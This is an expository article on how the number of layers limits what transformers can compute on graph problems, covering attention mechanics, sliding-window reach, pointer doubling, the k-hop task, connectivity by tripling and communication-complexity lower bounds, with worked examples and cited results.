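# How the Number of Layers Limits What a Transformer Can Compute on Graphs

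## What do depth, range and graph problems mean for a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers. The number of layers is the same for every input, so a model with 52 layers uses all 52 whether a question is easy or hard. Theoretical computer scientists have asked which problems a transformer with a given number of layers can solve, and which it can't solve however well it is trained.

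A graph consists of vertices and edges that join pairs of vertices, like stations and the tracks between them. Graph problems have exact definitions, and decades of theory already cover how hard they are for ordinary computers. They also resemble reasoning in that the answer often depends on a chain of facts. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) uses path-finding as a symbolic stand-in for multi-step reasoning, since searching a graph involves choosing among branches and backing out of dead ends.

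### One attention layer

Take an input of $n$ tokens. On entry to a layer the model holds a vector $x_i$ of $m$ numbers at each position $i$. For the first layer, this vector encodes the token and its place in the sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the field, give the standard form of what happens next. Three matrices, whose entries come from training, turn each vector into a query, a key and a value:

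$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. The layer compares every query with every key and gets a score for each pair of positions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and a high score means a good match. The softmax function then turns the scores of position $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1, and position $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values:

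$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{s_{it}}}, \qquad y_i = x_i + W_O \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

If three positions have scores of 4, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so nearly all of the weighted sum comes from the best match. The matrix $W_O$ maps this sum back to $m$ numbers, and the layer adds the result to the old vector $x_i$. Most models run several such comparisons in parallel in each layer, using separate attention heads. Each head has its own matrices, and the layer combines their results.

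Last comes a feed-forward network, the same one at every position, which processes each $y_i$ by itself:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = y_i + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 y_i + b_1) + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (Real models also rescale the vectors between steps, which these formulas leave out.)

The score $s_{ij}$ depends only on $x_i$ and $x_j$. The softmax brings in the other positions only through a single total that rescales all of position $i$'s weights by the same factor, so no third token can change how well $i$ and $j$ match. The feed-forward network may compute something complicated, but it works on one position at a time. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) even lets it compute any function of a single position's vector. This assumption gives the network more power than it has in practice, and it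 leaves communication between positions as the only bottleneck.

Language models that write text add a causal mask, which limits position $i$ to itself and earlier positions. Sanford and colleagues mostly analyse transformers without the mask, but their lower bounds on depth also hold with it.

### Measures of size

A few numbers describe how much a transformer can do in one pass. The table gives them for the model in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an open-weight language model that runs on a single consumer graphics card once compressed.

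| Measure | Symbol | Meaning | Muse Glimmer 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | $L$ | attention layers applied one after another | 52 |
| Width | $m$ | numbers held at each position | 6,656 |
| Heads | $H$ | comparisons side by side in one layer | 32, of 128 numbers each |
| Precision | $p$ | bits per number | 16 (before compression) |

The representation size, $Hdp$, is the number of heads times the embedding dimension (another name for the width) times the precision. Ma and Sojoudi treat it as a measure of how many bits of information a position can take in from one attention layer. For Muse Glimmer the formula gives about 3.4 million bits, which is too high because it assumes that every head's output has the full width. Each of the 32 heads outputs only 128 numbers of 16 bits each, so the real figure is 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes. A prompt of 128,000 tokens, drawn from Meta's vocabulary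 of 202,048, could carry more than two million bits. No position can therefore receive all of a long prompt in one layer, so the weights have to select what matters.

A bound on "width" can mean different things in different papers. Kolaitis and Sengupta use the word for the whole product $Hdp$, and Sanford and colleagues state some of their width bounds for the product $mH$.

What counts as a layer has also become less obvious. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) lists 36 attention layers for Qwen3-8B, but 16 attention layers and 48 "linear attention" layers for a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. A linear-attention layer updates a fixed-size state as it moves through the text instead of comparing all pairs of positions. Theorems about 64 layers of ordinary attention don't automatically apply to such a model.

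### A graph as input

This small example graph has five vertices, A to E, and five one-way edges: A→B, B→C, B→D, C→D and E→D. A transformer only accepts sequences, so we must first convert the graph into one.

The most direct way to write a graph as a prompt is to list its edges. In the format Ma and Sojoudi use, each edge takes three tokens: the vertex it leaves, the vertex it enters, and a marker that closes the edge. One token opens the prompt, and three at the end give the target vertex, a signal to begin and the starting vertex. The example graph takes 19 tokens. In part of their theory, Sanford and colleagues use a more compact list with one token per vertex, one per edge and one for the question, so the same graph takes 11 tokens. The order of the edges carries no information in either format.

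Alternatively each vertex gets a single token that holds its row of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two vertices and a 0 elsewhere. Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Tokenization*, define this format for undirected graphs, so the arrows drop out:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
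| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The input is now five tokens long, each with five numbers, and a trained matrix maps each row to a vector of the model's width. All of a vertex's neighbours are listed at one position from the start, whereas an edge list scatters them across the prompt. However, the rows get longer as the graph grows.

A *hop* is one step along an edge. *Connectivity* is the problem of deciding whether a path joins two vertices, or all of them, ignoring the direction of the edges. In this graph, every pair is connected. Deleting the edge between D and E would cut E off from the other vertices, so a single edge can change the answer for vertices far from it.

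*Directed reachability* is the problem of deciding whether a path that follows the arrows leads from one vertex to another. You can follow the arrows from A to B, C and D, but not to E, because the only edge at E points away from it.

The *shortest path* between two vertices is the one with the fewest hops. Ignoring the arrows, the shortest path from A to E goes through B and D and takes three hops, while the route that also passes through C takes four. The *diameter* is the largest shortest-path distance between any two connected vertices. It is 3 in this graph, because no pair is farther apart than A and E. Other questions can be answered without following a chain of edges. For example, we can find the degree of D, which is 3, by counting the edges that meet there.

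### Distance in the text and distance in the graph

In an edge list for a large graph, two edges that share a vertex may be thousands of tokens apart, and shuffling the list can put them side by side without changing any distance in the graph. The sum over $j$ in the attention formula runs over all positions, so one layer can connect the first token of a prompt to the last as directly as it connects two adjacent tokens.

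This holds for full attention, which most of the theory assumes. Many current models limit attention to reduce computation. In most of Muse Glimmer's layers, a position attends only to a window of 2,048 tokens, so distance in the text matters again in those layers. Meta's description is inconsistent about how many layers are local. The text gives three local layers for each global one, while the table of dimensions gives two, so either 13 or 17 of the 52 layers can span the whole prompt. In the model described in SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), each position attends to 2,048 others, about 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token input, but a small scoring network selects them from anywhere in the text.

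Even with full attention, a transformer needs additional layers for a chain of lookups in which each depends on the one before. Suppose the model must find the vertices two hops from A along the arrows. It has to find the edge from A to B, then the edges from B to C and D. The second search needs B as its search term. But a layer computes all its queries from the vectors that enter it, so no query can include the result of a lookup in the same layer. Adding heads doesn't help, because they all start from the same vectors. A second layer can search for B because its input vectors already include the first layer's results.

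The obvious way to follow a chain is one hop per layer, but a transformer may need fewer layers. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so different positions can join different stretches of the chain. A model's *range*, the largest number of hops over which it can correctly combine information, may therefore be larger than its number of layers.

A single hop can also take a small transformer two layers, depending on how the input lists the edges. In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025) studied the task of returning the value that belongs to a given key in a list of pairs. Finding where the edge out of A leads is a task of this kind. A small one-layer transformer can do it if each key shares a position with its value. In Ma and Sojoudi's prompt, however, the two ends of an edge occupy neighbouring positions, so the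 token B in the edge A→B carries no information about A. A query for A finds A's own position, but the wanted token is in the next position. Hampe and colleagues proved that small one-layer transformers cannot solve this version when they round their numbers to $p$ bits, where "small" means that $Hdp$ grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input length. Small two-layer transformers can, because the first layer copies each token's predecessor into its position, so that B also carries the label A, and the second layer runs the search.

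### Growing inputs and fixed models

A transformer can decide connectivity on five vertices by memorizing the answers. Five vertices allow ten possible undirected edges and hence 1,024 graphs, and a modest network can store the answer for each. Twenty vertices allow 190 edges and more than $10^{57}$ graphs, which is far too many to memorize, so the model needs a general method. Theorists therefore let the input grow without bound and ask how fast the model has to grow with it.

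Kolaitis and Sengupta use one transformer with a constant number of layers for inputs of any length, though they let its width and precision depend on that length. Hampe and colleagues instead use a family of transformers, one for each maximum length $n$, and measure how their sizes grow with $n$. In such theorems, precision typically grows like $\log n$, about the number of bits needed to index $n$ positions.

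*Fixed depth* means that the number of layers does not change as the input grows. *Logarithmic depth* means that the number of layers increases by a constant amount each time the input doubles in size. If that amount is one layer, a transformer needs about 10 layers for a graph with a thousand vertices and about 20 for a graph with a million.

A real model has one depth and one maximum input length, so neither description strictly fits it. A limit of 128,000 tokens is about 17 doublings from a single token, so a logarithmic-depth method that used three layers per doubling would fit in Muse Glimmer's 52 layers, but one that used thirty would need about 500. Theorems of this kind often don't state the number of layers per doubling, which determines whether a result applies to a model of a given size. Similarly, a proof that fixed depth fails on large enough inputs may not give the input size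 at which failure begins.

A transformer may not learn everything it could compute. Most of the theory concerns *expressivity*, whether any setting of the weights solves the problem. If no such setting exists, more data or training won't help, but even if one does, training may not find it. Hampe and colleagues give the example of parity, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Multi-layer transformers can compute parity, but training them to do so has so far required a carefully staged curriculum. In their own experiments with key and value in the same position, small transformers learned the lookup, but only with more width than the four numbers per position that suffice in the proof.

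Even on an easy problem, there can be a wide gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns from training. Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer of small width can compute the degree of a vertex, which is the number of edges attached to it. When they trained a transformer with 60 million parameters on this task, it gave the right degree about 32 percent of the time after 1,000 examples and about 92 percent after 100,000.

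## How far can information travel through a given number of layers?

When attention covers only a window, the farthest distance follows from simple counting. Suppose each position attends to $W$ positions: itself and the $W-1$ before it. One layer can then carry information forward by at most $W-1$ positions. In the next layer, the position at the far edge of the window already holds information from its own window, so the reach grows by another $W-1$. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write this as a recursion for $R_L$, the greatest distance over which an input token can affect a vector after $L$ layers:

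$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_{L+1} = R_L + (W-1), \qquad \text{so} \quad R_L = L(W-1)$$

With a window of $W = 4$ tokens, position 10 draws on positions 7 to 10 after one layer, 4 to 10 after two, and 1 to 10 after three. If all 52 layers of Muse Glimmer used its window of 2,048 tokens, the last position could draw on tokens at most 106,444 positions back, so it could not reach the start of a 128,000-token prompt.

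Most current designs include some full-attention layers, and these remove the limit. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model whose first layer has full attention, with another full-attention layer after every three windowed ones. Each windowed layer therefore receives vectors that already draw on all the earlier text. Replacing full layers with windowed ones at that ratio alone made the model worse, but the developers recovered most of the loss by giving the windowed layers more key and value heads.

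The reach grows linearly because the window is one contiguous block. *LT2* (2026), which studies models that run the same layer repeatedly, proves the same formula for $T$ passes. It contrasts this with a pattern in which each position also attends to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on positions before it. Information can then travel a distance of 11 in three jumps (8 + 2 + 1). The smallest distance that needs more than $T$ jumps is $2^{T+1}-1$, so ten layers cover every distance up to 2,046 tokens using these jumps alone.

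### How much of the window's reach trained models use

The formula $L(W-1)$ gives the distance to the farthest token that could affect the output, but doesn't measure how much of that token's information arrives. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) noted that using distant context takes several hops of attention, which are harder to learn. According to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), the range that models use in practice grows much more slowly than $LW$, and models favour recent tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the useful range stays proportional to $W$ regardless of the number of layers.

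A blog post, *what i've been reading* (2025), summarizes the derivation. Without residual connections (the step that adds a position's old vector to what attention brings in), information spreads in a bell curve. If every layer divides its attention evenly over the window, two standard deviations of that spread give an effective range of about $0.58\,W\sqrt{L}$. For 100 layers and a window of 1,000, the range is 5,800 tokens instead of roughly 100,000. With residual connections, most of a position's vector carries over from the previous layer. If attention contributes 5 percent per layer, a token 100 windows away has an influence of at most $0.05^{100}$, or about $10^{-130}$, and the effective range shrinks to about twice the window.

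These figures assume that attention mixes tokens in fixed proportions. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on one distant token, and later layers can amplify the information from that token, so the derivation doesn't set a limit on trained models.

DeLise and Cromelin tested how far information can travel by limiting attention in five open-weight models to a window of 512 tokens, without retraining them. They hid a secret code in filler text and, at the end of the prompt, compared the scores each model gave to four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. When the code was just outside the last position's window, accuracy was 32 percent for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 47 percent for Qwen2.5 3B, 82 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 97 percent for Mistral 7B and 100 percent for Muse Glimmer. Since the last position could not attend to the code, the successful models must have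 relayed it through positions in between.

In a harder version, the prompt began with a statement that the code would follow a certain marker. This was followed by at least 512 tokens of filler, the marker and the code, and then enough filler to push the code out of the window too. Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9 percent and Mistral 39.9 percent, while the other models stayed close to chance. The opening statement was never more than about 1,800 tokens from the end of the prompt, whereas 52 layers with this window could in principle carry information over 26,000 tokens. So some trained models relay information, but on this task they became unreliable at distances far below the theoretical limit. The two best models both use windows in their published designs, which may have helped, although the five models differ in many other ways.

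### Pointer doubling

With full attention, distance in the text is no obstacle, but following a chain of lookups still takes multiple layers. *Pointer doubling* reduces the number needed. Suppose each position in the chain A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H→I starts out storing its immediate successor. In the first layer, A attends to B and copies B's successor, C, while C attends to D and copies E. In the second layer, A attends to C and copies E, its fourth successor. A third layer takes A to I, its eighth.

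| Lookups so far | A knows | B knows | C knows | E knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | C | D | F |
| 1 | C | D | E | G |
| 2 | E | F | G | I |
| 3 | I | – | – | – |

Write $s_r(x)$ for the vertex $r$ steps after $x$. Each layer computes

$$s_{2^{i+1}}(x) = s_{2^i}\big(s_{2^i}(x)\big)$$

for every $x$ at once. A could not do this alone: it can jump from C to E only because C has been doing its own lookup in the meantime.

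Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned this into a precise result about transformers. Their *k-hop* task starts from a simple rule for continuing a text: find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, and output the token that came after it. The k-hop task applies the rule $k$ times, each time starting from the position it has just reached. One of their examples is this string:

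| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

The last token is *a*. The previous *a* is at position 6, and *b* follows it at position 7, so the one-hop answer is *b*. From position 7, the previous *b* is at position 4, and *c* follows it at position 5, so the two-hop answer is *c*. No *c* appears before position 5, so the three-hop question has no answer. In graph terms, each position has at most one arrow, which points to an earlier position, and the task is to follow $k$ arrows.

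Their construction uses two layers to find the arrows, with the same copy-and-search lookup that an edge list requires, except that the search picks the most recent match. Each further layer doubles the number of hops an arrow spans, so after $\ell$ layers each position stores where $2^{\ell-2}$ hops lead. The construction needs only one attention head and constant width, and its precision grows logarithmically with the input length.

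The theorem gives the number of layers as

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Sixteen hops therefore take six layers, and a thousand take eleven. If $k$ isn't a power of two, each position carries a second pointer that adds up the powers of two that make up $k$. The count looks slightly optimistic in that case. For $k = 3$ the formula gives three layers, but after three layers the doubling has covered only two hops, and the remaining hop takes another lookup. Rounding up instead of down would fix this, and it makes no difference to the logarithmic growth. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky also showed that small transformers can't do much better than logarithmic depth, if a conjecture about parallel computation is true.

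Restricting attention to windows can destroy the advantage. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky considered a design in which each position sees the positions within a distance $w$, plus every $g$-th position in the whole text. For an input of length $N$, they proved that any such model that solves the k-hop task satisfies

$$L \geq k \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left(w + \frac{N}{gk}\right) mHp = \Omega\!\left(\frac{N}{k^2}\right)$$

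where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". With a small window, few globally visible positions and a small representation size (here $mHp$), the model needs at least one layer per hop. This result does not depend on a conjecture.

### Doubling in trained models

To test whether training produces such a solution, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky trained small GPT-2-style models with two to six layers. Each input had 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, and $k$ was a random number from 0 to 16. The main models had four heads and a width of 128, and were trained on fresh examples throughout 100,000 steps.

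| Layers | Largest $k$ with small error | $2^{L-2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 (the largest tested) | 16 |

Accuracy dropped steeply beyond these values. The three-layer model had an error rate of at most 1 percent for one and two hops, but its error then rose quickly. The two-layer model got at least 10 percent of answers wrong on every task beyond one hop. With four layers and 16 hops, the error was 61 percent, which is still better than random guessing among four letters. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky suggest that the small alphabet and short inputs let shallow models get some answers right without following the chain. Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but required many more parameters.

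The attention patterns also resemble the construction. On one 16-hop input, a head in the first layer of the six-layer model attended to the previous token, and a head in the second layer found the one-hop arrows. Heads in layers three to six attended to positions about 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, where exact doubling would give 1, 2, 4 and 8. The four-layer model, which failed at 16 hops, showed no such pattern in its later layers. This is fairly good evidence that the six-layer model learned a form of pointer doubling, though attention patterns alone don't prove what a model computes.

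### From doubling to tripling

In pointer doubling, each position holds a single pointer and reads the pointer stored where it leads. Attention can also compare whole sets of vertices, which can triple the range with each layer.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified model, the *disentangled transformer*. Its input is the adjacency matrix $A$ of an undirected graph with $n$ vertices, one row per token, with 1s on the diagonal so that every vertex counts as its own neighbour. The entry of $A^r$ for vertices $i$ and $j$ counts the walks of $r$ steps from $i$ to $j$. Because these self-loops let a walk stay at a vertex, the entry is positive exactly when $i$ and $j$ are at most $r$ hops apart. The model has to give a positive score to every connected pair and a zero or negative score to every other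 pair.

Each layer appends its result to the vectors instead of adding it to them:

$$h_0 = [\,I,\ A\,], \qquad h_\ell = \Big[\,h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\big)\,h_{\ell-1}\Big]$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $W_\ell$ holds the trained weights, and the output adds up all the $n \times n$ blocks of the last $h_\ell$. There is no softmax and no feed-forward network. If every $W_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the first layer computes

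$$h_0 h_0^{\top} = I + A^2, \qquad (I + A^2)\,h_0 = [\,I + A^2,\ A + A^3\,]$$

and $A^3$ appears after a single layer. In general, a layer that starts with $A^r$ multiplies three copies of it: one from the queries, one from the keys and one from the values. Since $A^r A^r A^r = A^{3r}$, the highest power after $L$ layers is $3^L$. An $L$-layer model with these weights therefore decides connectivity correctly on every graph of diameter up to $3^L$.

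One attention layer can triple the distance that information travels. Suppose each vertex has a list of everything within $r$ hops. The attention score between $i$ and $k$ is positive if their lists overlap, which can happen when they are up to $2r$ hops apart. Vertex $i$ then receives $k$'s whole list, which extends another $r$ hops, for a total of $3r$. Following pointers only doubles the distance, because a pointer identifies a single vertex $r$ hops away and the pointer stored there adds $r$ more. If attention could run only along the edges of the graph, each layer would add just one hop.

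### Paths with nine and ten edges

In a two-layer example, $3^L = 9$ and the graph is a path with nine edges whose vertices are numbered 0 to 9. After one layer, every vertex has a list of all vertices within three hops. Vertex 0 has {0, 1, 2, 3} and vertex 6 has {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9}. The lists share vertex 3, so in the second layer vertex 0 attends to vertex 6 and receives its list, which includes 9. The two ends of the path then get a positive score, which is correct because exactly one nine-step walk joins them and their entry in $A^9$ is therefore 1.

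Now add a tenth edge and a vertex 10. To connect the two ends, vertex 0 has to attend to a vertex whose list includes 10:

| Vertex | List after one layer | Overlaps with vertex 0's list? | Includes 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 to 9 | yes, at 3 | no |
| 7 | 4 to 10 | no | yes |

Vertex 0 can attend only as far as vertex 6, but the nearest vertex that lists vertex 10 is vertex 7. The score for vertices 0 and 10, the two ends, is therefore exactly zero, and the model wrongly classifies them as disconnected. It classifies every other pair correctly because no other pair is ten hops apart. A third layer would fix the error and work for diameters up to 27.

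Ye and colleagues proved that for any nonnegative weights, not just the identity matrix, there is a graph of diameter $3^L + 1$ on which the model makes a mistake. The graph needs at least $\tfrac{7}{3} \cdot 3^L + 2$ vertices, which is 23 for two layers, and it need not be connected. For example, a model could give a positive score to every pair of vertices that each have many edges, but it would then sometimes treat vertices in separate parts of a graph as connected.

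The proof separates models by whether attention ever gives a positive score to two vertices in separate components. If it never does, information spreads at most $3^\ell$ hops in $\ell$ layers, by the same counting as in the path example, so the model misses a connected pair that is $3^L + 1$ hops apart. If it does on some graph, a small set of vertices and edges is enough to cause the positive score, with at most 12 vertices for two layers. One can copy this set into a new graph and add a path of ten edges on 11 other vertices, which accounts for the total of 23. The path gives the new graph a diameter of 10, but it doesn't cause the model's error, which is to connect two vertices that have no path between them.

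### What the theorem leaves open for ordinary transformers

Nonnegative weights matter to the proof because nonnegative terms can't cancel. Once a pair has a positive score, the score stays positive in later layers, and adding edges to a graph can never lower a score. Ordinary transformers also have negative weights, so a model could connect too many pairs early on and subtract the wrong ones later. Ye and colleagues do not prove whether this would allow a larger diameter. They cite a result that any transformer without feed-forward networks can be rewritten in disentangled form, but the rewritten weights may be negative.

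The proof also doesn't deal with the extra information that softmax would let through. In the ten-edge path, the attention score from vertex 0 to vertex 7 is exactly zero, which ReLU turns into no attention. Softmax would turn it into a small positive weight, because $e^0 = 1$, so some information from vertex 7 would reach vertex 0. Vertices in separate components would also exchange a little information, and the model would need to distinguish the useful traces from the rest.

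The feed-forward network is a bigger obstacle to extending the $3^L$ limit to ordinary transformers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky point out that a transformer whose width matches the length of its input can gather the whole input at one position. If the feed-forward network can compute any function, it can then solve the problem there, and the graph's diameter makes no difference. Any such extension therefore has to restrict either the width or what the feed-forward network can compute.

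Even the positive half of the result relies on large vectors. The disentangled transformer ends with $2^{L+1}n$ numbers per vertex, which is 8,000 for two layers and a thousand vertices. That is more than Muse Glimmer's width of 6,656, whereas pointer doubling works with constant width. In experiments, Ye and colleagues found the same nine-hop threshold in a two-layer transformer with feed-forward networks and unrestricted weights, but it still used ReLU attention.

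### Edge order and the causal mask

The adjacency matrix gives each vertex all its neighbours at the start, and the disentangled transformer has no causal mask. A language model that reads a list of facts has neither advantage. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, studied this case with chains of facts such as A→B and B→C, written as pairs of tokens in any order, followed by the starting point. They assumed that a position can pass everything it holds to any later position that shares a value with it. Under these rules, the largest number of steps $S$ that $L$ layers can follow lies in the range

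$$2^{L-1} - 1 \;\leq\; S \;\leq\; \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}$$

and the order of the facts determines where. With three layers, the range is three to four steps. Consider A→B→C→D→E, starting from A. The first layer joins the two tokens of each fact. If C→D comes after both B→C and D→E in the text, it can collect both in the second layer, and so it holds everything from B to E. Meanwhile the starting point has found B. In the third layer it matches B and receives E, four steps away. In any other order, the mask prevents C→D from collecting both neighbours, and three layers reach only D.

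Tian and colleagues tested this by training three-layer transformers. The models solved three-step problems perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 46.1 percent on four steps and 25.1 percent on five. On four-step problems, accuracy was about 90 percent when the facts came in the favourable order and about 20 percent otherwise. The bounds hold for the propagation rules, which model how transformers pass on information, and not for every possible transformer. Still, the rules predict this difference between orders, which would not follow simply from deeper transformers being better.

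For directed graphs with branches, Ma and Sojoudi constructed transformers that reach vertices $1 + 2^{L-3}$ hops ahead for any $L \geq 3$, with proofs checked in the proof language Lean. Because of the branches, the early layers first collect each vertex's neighbours, and each later layer then doubles the radius. The construction shows that $L$ layers are enough for this range, but it does not rule out a larger one.

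| Work | What the model follows | Hops with $L$ layers | With 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Sojoudi | arrows in an edge list | $1 + 2^{L-3}$ | 9 |
| Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky | arrows between repeated tokens | $2^{L-2}$, for powers of two | 16 |
| Tian and colleagues | a chain of facts, with causal mask | $2^{L-1}-1$ to $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ | 31 to 121 |
| Ye and colleagues | undirected edges in an adjacency matrix | $3^L$ | 729 |

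Much of the difference between 9 and 729 comes from the input format and the width. An adjacency matrix already lists each vertex's neighbours, whereas a transformer given an edge list must use extra layers to assemble them. Greater width also lets each vector hold a whole set of vertices instead of a single pointer.

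## What is proved impossible for a few layers without any unproved assumption?

A construction such as pointer doubling shows that a certain number of layers is enough, but a proof that a number of layers is too small must rule out every setting of the weights. Theorists usually also let the feed-forward network compute any function. Most of these proofs use communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when each knows only part of the input. For many questions, theorists know this minimum almost exactly. If the two people could run a small transformer together by exchanging fewer bits than the minimum, the transformer can't answer the question correctly.

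### One layer as an exchange of messages

Suppose Alice holds one part of a prompt and Bob holds the rest. Both know the model's weights and the last token, where the model gives its answer, so both can compute the query at that position $i$. The attention formula divides one sum over positions by another, and each sum splits into Alice's part and Bob's part:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{Alice}} e^{s_{ij}} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{Bob}} e^{s_{ij}} v_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{Alice}} e^{s_{ij}} + \sum_{j \in \text{Bob}} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

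For each head, Alice sends Bob her part of the numerator, a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the head's output dimension, and her part of the denominator, a single number. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, the message has $H(d+1)p$ bits, at most $2Hdp$. Bob adds his own parts, divides, and applies the feed-forward network, which needs no further messages because it works on one position at a time.

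The length of Alice's message does not depend on how much text she holds. For one layer of Muse Glimmer, it is $32 \times 129 \times 16 = 66{,}048$ bits. A full proof must also handle rounding, because the exponentials can be very large. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) do this by allowing extra bits per number, which multiplies the total by about $\log\log N$ for $N$ tokens. The examples below omit this small factor.

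### Composing two functions on 1,000 items

In a company of 1,000 people, a table $g$ gives each person's manager and a table $f$ gives each person's mentor. The question is who mentors person 1's manager, and the answer is $f(g(1))$. The prompt has 1,000 tokens for $f$, one per person, then 1,000 tokens for $g$, and finally a token for person 1.

Let Alice hold $f$ and Bob hold $g$. The query at the last position depends only on "person 1", so Alice's message depends on $f$ but not on $g$. Bob completes the layer and reads off the answer. He can then keep the same message, swap in a different table $g$ in which person 1 has another manager, and run his half of the calculation again. After trying all 1,000 possible managers he knows every entry of $f$. There are $1000^{1000}$ possible tables, so the message must satisfy

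$$H(d+1)p \;\geq\; 1000 \log_2 1000 \approx 9{,}966 \text{ bits}.$$

A layer with four heads of 32 numbers each, the size used in the k-hop experiments, sends only 2,112 bits at 16-bit precision, so no choice of weights lets it answer this question for all tables. One layer of Muse Glimmer's size sends enough bits for 1,000 people, but not for more than about 5,300.

With two layers, a transformer can look up the manager first and then that one person's mentor, using about ten bits for each lookup. A single layer needs far more bits because Alice has to send her sums before anyone knows which entry of $f$ matters.

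Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in 2024 that one transformer layer cannot reliably compose functions on large enough domains. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, some researchers have linked this limit to hallucinations, the false statements these models produce. The theorem only weakly supports that link, because language models have dozens of layers and two are enough to compose functions.

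### The induction heads task

The *induction heads* task is the k-hop task with a single hop. The argument about managers and mentors also applies here, but the prompt is split differently. Alice holds the tokens at even positions and Bob those at odd positions. The prompt ends in the token *c*, and Bob also writes *c* at one earlier odd position of his choice, with filler at the others. The correct output is the token Alice wrote right after that earlier *c*.

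Alice's message doesn't depend on where Bob put his *c*, so Bob can try every position and recover all of Alice's tokens. With Meta's vocabulary of 202,048, each token can carry up to 17.6 bits. A single layer of Muse Glimmer's size therefore fails on some prompts once they are longer than about 7,500 tokens.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky published the one-layer limit for this task in 2024. Yu, Bao and colleagues point out in *InfoFlow* (2026) that with two layers, a size that grows only logarithmically is enough. Ma and Sojoudi use a similar argument for graphs. They show that to find a vertex's only outgoing edge in a list of $M$ edges, one layer needs $Hdp$ to grow in proportion to $M$.

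### Matching pairs and matching triples

In 2023, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky compared two similar tasks on a list of $N$ numbers from 0 to $M-1$. In the pair task, the model must decide for each number whether it and another number in the list add up to a multiple of $M$. With $M = 24$, for example, 5 and 19 match. In the triple task, the model must decide for each number whether it and two others add up to a multiple of $M$, as 5, 8 and 11 do.

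One head with only three numbers per position solves the pair task. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and uses

$$q_i = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{M},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x_i}{M}\right), \quad k_j = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x_j}{M},\ -\sin\tfrac{2\pi x_j}{M}\right), \quad q_i \cdot k_j = \cos\tfrac{2\pi(x_i + x_j)}{M}$$

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the two numbers match, and multiplying it by a large constant means softmax gives almost no weight to lower scores. The third coordinate ensures that a blank token always gets the maximum score. The blank token has value 0 and every real token has value 1. If there is no match, the blank token gets nearly all the weight and the output is close to 0. With one match the output is close to ½, and with more it is higher, so the feed-forward network can distinguish these cases.

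For the triple task, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that one layer needs

$$mpH \;\geq\; \frac{cN}{\log\log N}$$

for some constant $c > 0$, where $m$ is the embedding dimension. The proof starts from a scheduling problem. Alice and Bob each have a list of the days on which they are free, out of $n$ days, and they want to know whether any day suits both. In the worst case, no method is guaranteed to settle this with fewer than $n$ bits.

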